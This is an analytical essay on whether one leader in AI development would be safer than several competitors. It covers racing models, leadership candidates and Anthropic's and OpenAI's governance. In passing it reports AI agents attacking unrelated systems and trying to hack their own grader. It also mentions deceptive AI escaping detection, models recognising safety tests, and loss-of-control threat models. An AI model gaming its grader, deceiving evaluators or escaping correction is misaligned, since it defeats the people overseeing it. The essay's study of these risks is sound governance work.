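# Does the Safety Case for a Single AI Leader Depend on Who Leads?

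## What does it mean for one actor to lead in AI, and why might that be safer?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each tries to stay ahead of the others. Many people who study AI risks consider this competition itself dangerous. Some of them make the single-leader argument, which holds that the transition to very advanced AI would be safer with one clear leader than with several close competitors, because a leader could slow down, invest in safety and stop reckless rivals. Critics reply that a leader without competitors would have nobody to restrain it.

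The general form of the argument is not about any particular leader. The leader is whoever actually decides how to build and use the most advanced AI. This might be a company, a government, a coalition or one person, and supporters of the argument have had quite different ones in mind.

### The main terms

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current level of AI capability. If one company finishes a model in January and its closest competitor would need until July to build one as good, the lead is six months. Test scores are only indirect evidence of the lead's length, since the same gap in points can take a few weeks to close in one year and many months in another.

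Unipolarity means that one actor is so far ahead in advanced AI that no other can soon match it. For example, a government project might have systems that do the work of thousands of skilled engineers while every other developer is still years from that point. The opposite is multipolarity. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay linked to the grants programme of the Foresight Institute, places the two on a spectrum that runs from a single global authority in charge of one superintelligent system to a loose network of people, institutions and AI agents.

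An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Suppose a developer's models can do the work of its research staff, and it can run thousands of copies around the clock. The better models they produce then do the next round of research even faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the possible pace by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. The Manhattan Project would then start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. This process may have begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

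A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. A state would have one if its AI-designed cyberweapons could disable every rival's nuclear forces before anyone could fire them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intelligence explosion might produce such a lead. Once AI systems do most AI research, whoever has the best systems also improves them fastest, so even a small lead at that point keeps growing and rivals can't close it. The paper calls this view the dominance doctrine. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, has built a programme for the United States on it. The reasoning requires the leader to keep its methods and models secret, because a rival who steals them closes the gap at once.

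Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. An incident at OpenAI that did little damage gives some idea of how this might look. According to Amodei, a swarm of the company's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines. That would be loss of control if nobody could shut the botnet down.

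A power grab is the use of AI by a person or small group to take or keep power without legitimate authority. For example, a president might cancel an election and rely on AI-run drones and AI administrators because soldiers and civil servants would refuse to help. In a power grab, the AI obeys and the danger comes from the people directing it. The single-leader argument is mostly about avoiding loss of control, but putting one actor far ahead makes a power grab easier, all else equal. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about how to weigh these two dangers.

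### How the argument works

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. Any of these could solve problems of global coordination, among which Bostrom listed dangerous arms races first. No one has authority over the competitors in an arms race, so each has to keep up with the others even if all of them would prefer to stop.

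Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI was one plausible route to a singleton, since the leader could use its technical superiority to keep others from catching up. A company that is only six months ahead is not a singleton, because it rules nobody. In a later paper on whether AI developers should publish their methods, Bostrom (2017) connected having a lead with safety. He argued that openness would narrow the gaps between competitors, and the harms he expected from that make up most of the argument for a single leader.

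The argument's first premise is that safety precautions take time and may also make a system worse at its job. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer who accepts such a handicap with rivals close behind may lose the race, so every competitor has a reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) derived this result from a formal model in *Racing to the precipice*.

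A large enough lead changes this calculation. Bostrom supposes that a method for controlling the system takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, perhaps because nobody can design the method until the system exists. A team with a two-month lead that does this work will finish four months behind a rival who skips it, but a team with a one-year lead can do the work and still finish six months ahead.

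The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If, for example, each developer independently had a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake, the risk would be 10 percent with one developer and about 41 percent with five. But who leads also matters, since a single leader with a 50 percent chance of a fatal mistake would be more dangerous than those five developers together. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If developers share code and methods, they may also share flaws, and each extra developer would then add less risk.

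None of this helps for long if a less careful developer builds the dangerous system a year later, so the leader has to deal with latecomers. Bostrom suggests that a frontrunner could get by with slower but safer AI for a while and use that time to secure enough global coordination to keep more dangerous systems from being launched. Supporters of the dominance doctrine disagree about the means. Amadori and colleagues report that some would have a coalition of democracies offer its rivals a deal once it was clearly ahead. The same advantage would also allow whoever held it to shut down other programmes by threat or attack.

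The argument also depends on how hard AI is to control. A leader's margin over its rivals gives it extra time to work on the problem, which matters most if control is too hard to solve in the middle of a race but could be solved with a year or two of concentrated work. If control were easy, nobody would need the extra time, and if it were impossible, the time would help only with stopping AI development altogether.

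### Spending a lead on safety

More recent writers treat a lead as a limited amount of time to use. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years of careful development. The US government might secure one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have two to nine months, which it would use for a rapid and possibly "janky" handover of the work to AI systems. If these estimates are roughly right, who leads determines how much time is available, regardless of whether the leader would use it well.

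A leader that slows down may keep its lead or lose it. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, note that Chinese developers draw part of their capability from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They would therefore measure the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down. That gap could be wider than a simple extrapolation implies, since a slower leader gives its followers less to copy, but it could also close quickly if most of the followers' progress is their own.

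Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for safety work. He asks companies in democratic countries to slow down together, rather than relying on one company to use up its lead alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted a slowdown that outsiders could verify and that held every company to the same rules at the same time. Such rules would give every company the extra time for safety work that only the leader has under the single-leader argument, so that argument is most persuasive to people who doubt the rules will come in time.

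### The lack of a check

Bostrom himself raised the main objection to a single leader from the start: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it or intervene. Some of its people leave, inventions reach it from abroad, and reformers can cite its more successful neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom added that it might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

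*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds three dangers to the list. An organisation with ultimate power attracts ruthless people who want to run it. It also has fewer outsiders checking its systems for flaws than a whole industry does, so a deceptive AI is more likely to go undetected. Finally, rivals who expect one actor to take over have a reason to strike first.

Someone can accept the case against racing and still reject the proposed leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely. But he objects to giving so much power over the pace of AI to Amodei, whose company is winning that race.

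Some defenders of competition hope that many AI systems, built by different people, would hold one another in check. Bostrom doubts this because systems built from the same template might all fail in the same way, and a balance among AIs need not favour humans, just as competition among early modern humans did not help other hominid species. This is a good answer to the idea that rival AIs will prevent loss of control. It is a weaker answer to the worry about power grabs, because the check on those comes from rival companies, courts and states, which can restrain one another even if their AI systems are much alike.

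A single leader could have internal checks. Bostrom notes that a singleton may contain as many independent groups with their own aims as a liberal democracy does. The strength of the objection therefore depends on what kind of organisation leads.

### Four candidates

A safety-focused company is a developer that says it exists partly to reduce AI risk. Anthropic is the usual example. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can get its competitors to adopt better practices, and has more influence over them if it is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

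A democratic government, most likely that of the United States, could lead through a centralised project, which replaces several competing developers with a single effort, usually run or overseen by government. Voters, courts and a legislature would have some control over the project. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and authoritarian regimes must not.

An international body would act for several states under an agreement among them. No such body builds frontier AI today, so arguments for one rely on analogies and proposed designs.

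An authoritarian state is one whose rulers the public cannot vote out, and China is the most relevant example here. Few people who argue for a single leader want that leader to be China, but a large lead would give Beijing the same room to slow down as it would give Washington.

The leader in AI can be a mix of company and government. In mid-2026 the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of US export controls, as Fortune reported. Anthropic had built the models, but the government had final control over their use during those weeks. A company under state direction may combine its own engineers with the government's aims, and it may lack the safeguards of either.

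### Who leads in December 2026

No actor is close to unipolarity on the public evidence. Anthropic has the strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored a record 174 on the index of the research group Epoch AI, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also came first in the mid-November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Only weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI joint first, so the lead among American companies is probably weeks or a few months. China's lag is harder to estimate. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest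 on record, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a lag of up to nine months. The choice of test explains some of this spread. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, mostly on private test material, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12, and the top open-weight models are Chinese. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart found that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six to seven months before. A fair estimate of the American lead, which also rests on far more computing power, is half a year or somewhat more. There are also many followers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a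 changing group of dozens in China.

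## Which parts of the argument depend on who leads?

Some benefits of a single leader would be the same whoever led. With one project far ahead, fewer developers work near the frontier at the same time, and thieves have fewer places to steal a model from. The rest of the argument depends on four conditions that one leader might meet and another might not. The leader has to recognise the danger (competence) and choose to use its lead for safety (values and incentives). Its rivals have to tolerate the lead (acceptance), and the leader must not abuse the power that the lead gives it (accountability).

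### Benefits that almost any leader would bring

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outdoes people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, a larger share of the industry's resources goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a certain number, companies keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a company that stayed out, so it may as well race and hope to win.

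Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar effect. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan fitted the model to the 75 percent figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

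A common rule could also slow the race without reducing the number of labs. In the same model, holding all three labs to one slow pace would cut the risk to 6 percent. Complete openness would have the same effect, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. But real releases are late and partial, and foreign rivals can read them too.

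All the labs in Gan's model are identical, so these results concern the number of developers and not their character. Character can still matter, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project to the race can help in some circumstances, even though it increases the number of developers.

The benefit for security is less certain. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. China might respond by speeding up its own work, in which case merging the Western projects would end the race between them but intensify the race with China. Some leaders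 would also guard a model better than others. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) ranks a national project as the most secure, followed by a project shared among American allies and then a private company.

### The racing model

Armstrong and colleagues began the formal study of AI races with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

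A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

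What the teams know about one another also affects their choices. Suppose that everyone's capability is public and that the best team is ahead of the second by an amount Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would give it about an s − Δ chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has an s chance of an outcome worth 1 − e. The two options are equally good when

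s = Δ / e

and this is the safety level the leader chooses, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would tempt the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that to 40 percent. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can afford complete safety. This is the single-leader argument in its barest form.

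If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1 in n with n teams. Gain and cost balance at s = µ / (e × n), again up to a maximum of 1. In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. With µ set to 1, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

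| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous with more teams or more enmity, and safer when skill matters more. The one exception is that extra teams reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

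Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that races are safest when competitors are ignorant of capabilities. A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gives a more mixed result. States that learn one another's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and have more reason to hurry. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage nearly decides the outcome, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model even the smallest advantage decides it.

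The teams in the racing model differ only in capability. They all know exactly how risky their choices are, and they agree on how good success would be and how bad disaster would be. A success counts as 1 for the winner whether it shares the benefits or sets up a dictatorship. If Anthropic were ahead of the Chinese government, swapping their positions would not change any number in the model. The model can therefore show that a longer lead is safer, but not which leader is safer.

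Enmity comes closest to filling this gap. The authors mention that it could vary between pairs of teams, and the formula for the leader's safety uses the follower's enmity towards the leader. A leader would therefore need a longer lead to be equally careful if its closest rival feared or hated it.

### The four conditions

Competence here means understanding the danger, which is different from being good at building AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend heavily on how harmful they believe loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both pause if they judge the harm to be large enough, and both race if they judge it to be small, most of all when they are nearly level. A leader that underrates the danger may therefore keep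 racing when a better-informed one would have used its lead to pause. A leader also has to know whether its precautions work. If it paused for six months and then relied on tests its AI had learned to recognise, it would have used up its lead for little benefit.

A leader can understand the danger and still race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that care only about profit, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster is possible whenever the most capable AI is ahead of that research. Of the two kinds of pattern they compare, only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only holding back is stable when it is high. In between, either can last. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by continuing to race and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races for about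 1.5 percent more profit.

These companies count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the losses to society, so a leader with broader concerns would slow down in some situations where a profit-seeker would not. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a government that cared only about national advantage might behave much like a company that cared only about profit.

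An impatient leader could accept a higher risk of catastrophe even without rivals. Gan's equations imply that a lab with no rivals would keep delaying as long as the safety gained from another month outweighed the loss from waiting. If the lab discounted the future at 3 percent a year, the rate Gan uses, the risk of catastrophe would be 6 percent. At 9 percent a year the risk would be 12 percent, and at 33 percent a year it would be 33 percent. A company short of cash or a president near the end of a term might well discount the future that steeply.

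A leader's incentives also change with its position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, and officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who fell behind in a race game chose unsafe development more often. If players in that game could only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety would be stable only when unsafe development carried at least a 52 percent risk of losing everything. A developer's good conduct while comfortably ahead is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if its lead shrank.

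Acceptance matters because rivals may take preventive action, using sabotage, coercion or attack to stop the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals might see a limited strike on data centres as less dangerous than permanent vulnerability.

How threatened rivals feel depends partly on who leads. Belfield argues that a rival would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a project run by several allies, since it is hard to secretly persuade all of them to attack. A rival might also keep racing. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Whether a given lead is safe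 could therefore depend on the rival.

Accountability can fail even when the AI is under control and rivals pose no threat. Forethought points out that a single project could have checks and balances, but that these would be set by policy and so easier to remove than competitive pressure. With fewer outsiders checking the AI, someone could also more easily make it secretly loyal to one person. On the risk of misuse, Belfield ranks a national project as the worst of his three options and a company as second worst, partly because a government could use the AI to undermine democracy at home.

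### Putting the conditions together

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power as successive barriers, all of which a state has to get past to win a race. The four conditions are similar in that the argument needs all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some leader has a 0.9 chance of recognising the danger, a 0.6 chance of spending its lead on safety, a 0.8 chance that rivals tolerate it and a 0.7 chance of not abusing its power. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is

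0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.30

Raising the weakest figure from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring the total to about 0.45, while making competence certain would bring it only to about 0.34. A leader that is excellent in three respects can still be a poor choice because of the fourth.

The case for a particular leader holds only if a good outcome is more likely under that leader than with several developers. If the chance with several developers were 0.35, a leader with a 0.30 chance of a good outcome would make things worse, and one with a 0.45 chance would make them better. Someone who doesn't know who will lead would have to average the chances across the possible leaders.

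The comparison is rough because it leaves out how hard AI is to control. It also treats loss of control and a power grab as equally bad, which not everyone would accept.

A more serious problem is that the conditions are probably not independent. The same four figures allow any joint chance from 0 to 0.6. The chances of failure are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 1, so if no two failures ever occurred together, one would always occur and the plan would never work. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the plan would work whenever the leader chose to spend its lead on safety, which is 60% of the time.

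Meeting one condition can make another easier to meet. A leader that understands the danger is more likely to spend its lead on safety, and courts that could stop a power grab might also reassure foreign rivals. The conditions can also conflict. Secrecy protects a model from thieves but hides abuses from the legislature. A leader convinced that reckless AI would kill everyone may be the most willing to use force against other developers, which would make those developers less willing to tolerate the leader.

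A better method is to estimate each chance assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The 0.6 might become 0.65 for a leader already known to recognise the danger. The chance that rivals would tolerate such a careful leader might be 0.85, and the chance that it would not abuse its power might be 0.8. The product is then about 0.40 instead of 0.30, which moves it from below 0.35 to above it.

### What each version has to assume

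Belfield's rankings show how uneven a leader's qualities can be. He compares the three kinds of project on seven properties, and the company comes first only on feasibility and the national project only on security. The allied project comes first on the other five and last on feasibility. These are one author's judgements, and they leave out authoritarian states. Each version of the single-leader argument needs its own assumptions about the four conditions:

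| Leader | Competence | Values and incentives | Acceptance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused company | Its staff notice warning signs in their own models, and its executives believe them | It gives up revenue, and perhaps its lead, despite pressure from investors | Its own government leaves it in charge, and foreign states do not treat it as a weapon of that government | Someone outside the company can overrule its executives |
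| Democratic government | Officials recruit people who understand the technology, and listen to them | It slows down even if it started the project to beat a rival | Nuclear-armed rivals do not attack a project that might disarm them | Courts, legislature and elections still restrain an executive that controls the AI |
| International body | Member states agree on what counts as dangerous soon enough to act | Members put shared safety above national advantage | The major powers join and do not run secret projects | Members can restrain both the body's staff and its strongest member |
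| Authoritarian state | Bad news about the AI reaches the rulers, and they believe it | The rulers prefer safety to a faster gain in power | Democracies tolerate a lead over which they have no say | The rulers restrain themselves, or other powerful people can restrain them, without free elections |

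## Would a safety-focused company use a lead well?

Two of the leading AI companies began as attempts to make AI safer. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and several of its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Neither has held the kind of lead described in the single-leader argument, so the evidence is what they have done with small leads and what they have promised to do with larger ones.

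### The case for a careful company

The people who best understand how a frontier model misbehaves usually work for the company that built it, and they can test a precaution before anyone outside has seen the model. To keep its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, for example, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) credits its safety policy with prompting this work. In February 2026 it also set out to build an automated system that would find ways around the classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give the completion date as October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific enough that a failure would have been hard to hide.

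A company can also change its priorities quickly. In the months before November 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others were also moving at the time, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. For a shift like this, a government project might need new money from a legislature, and an international body would have to persuade its members.

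A safety-focused company can also influence its rivals, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Part of this works through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The best-documented example of this influence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed, and note that the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

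These companies may have had other reasons to write a framework, and writing one takes little effort. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of some of the other large AI companies supported him within two days, which also took little effort. The examples are good evidence that rivals copy easy practices, but we can learn little from them about whether a rival would give up months of progress because Anthropic had done so.

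Finally, supporters argue that if the careful company stayed out, less careful ones would lead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if the company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly says that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge itself. The argument is strong if other developers would reach the same capabilities at about the same time, but weaker if the careful company is one of the main reasons frontier AI is advancing so fast.

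### "Better us than them"

This last argument has a history. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and the same fear later arose there. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, reminded Musk of Musk's own worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

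Musk left OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded xAI. Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Amodei says the idea was that a company that built AI carefully could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Each of these steps added a competitor. If Gan's figures of 53 percent risk with two labs and 75 percent with three were right, a third lab would have to cut the risk by almost 30 percent, through its own caution and its influence on the other two, just to make up for its own entry. This comparison may be too harsh on Anthropic, because its founders would probably have gone on building AI somewhere else, and OpenAI might have moved faster if they had stayed. But it does show how large an effect the race to the top needs to have.

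Another problem is that anyone can use this reasoning. OpenAI's founders used it against Google, and American companies now use it against China. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticizes a recent version by the writer Scott Alexander, in which the good AI companies get as far ahead as they can, work on safety, and release their models at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and openly domineering plans for American supremacy, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys conclude that they should go faster. Alexander considers his plan a fallback. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

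OpenAI's charter included a promise that could reduce the number of competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, which presumably left it to judge whether a rival qualified.

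The promise seems to have lapsed without a formal withdrawal. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had published new principles in April, which Euronews (2026) reported do not mention stepping aside. The timing condition may well hold by now, since Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, yet OpenAI continues to compete with Anthropic. Altman now says the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds what he calls the "ring of power", which rules out any single leader, including OpenAI.

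### Who can overrule the executives

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets directors put safety first but does little to make them, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would choose a growing share of the board, and a majority within four years. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent.

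The Trust has less say in particular decisions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, and need explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. So the trustees cannot veto a policy change, although they could later replace directors who approved a bad one.

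Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside checks. In February, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust when choosing external reviewers for its risk reports. By July it needed the Trust's approval, and the Trust could also request a review itself. Another change weakened an internal check. The February version promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, while the July version promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may well be improvements, but the policy does not firmly bind a company that can rewrite its own thresholds every few weeks.

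Anthropic believes that developers of AI able to automate research should restrict what their own insiders, including the chief executive, can do with it. Such restrictions would guard against power grabs, for example by making it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model. But the February policy only recommends them for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot unconditionally commit to following that recommendation alone.

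OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has stronger powers on paper. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, it can remove them, and its safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk. In safety and security decisions, the directors may consider only the mission. However, the company has some control over how it words that mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company revised the statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured.

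Such powers have had one real test, in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to overrule the chief executive, but the employees and investors it needed were on his side. The trustees of a company far ahead in AI would face the same difficulty with much more money at stake.

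The newest check on AI companies is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and in September 2026 he committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for rivals. In October Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, lets Anthropic require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR and three other groups, each working within an agreed scope. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

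This is perhaps the best recent evidence for the race to the top, because OpenAI gave outsiders access two months after Anthropic promised to. It also makes other promises easier to believe, because someone outside the company can now check them. But METR can only report what it finds. A bank supervisor has the backing of a regulator that can fine or close the bank, while METR would have to rely on embarrassing the company or on a government noticing its findings and acting on them.

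### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic had described its original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On February 24, 2026, it dropped the pledge, though it kept all its existing safeguards.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The US government had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. The main argument was the one about less careful developers setting the pace. Semafor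 quotes an Anthropic executive asking what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The pledge gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since the admission would have been so expensive. They prefer honesty about these limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they point out that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding, and that it now sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

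Their defence is reasonable, but it should worry anyone who wants a company to lead. If the pledge was never likely to hold, people were wrong to be confident in it, and there is similar reason to doubt the newer promises. The change also makes most of Anthropic's restraint depend on what its competitors do.

The exception is a promise about what Anthropic would do if it were clearly ahead. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that dramatically speeds up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

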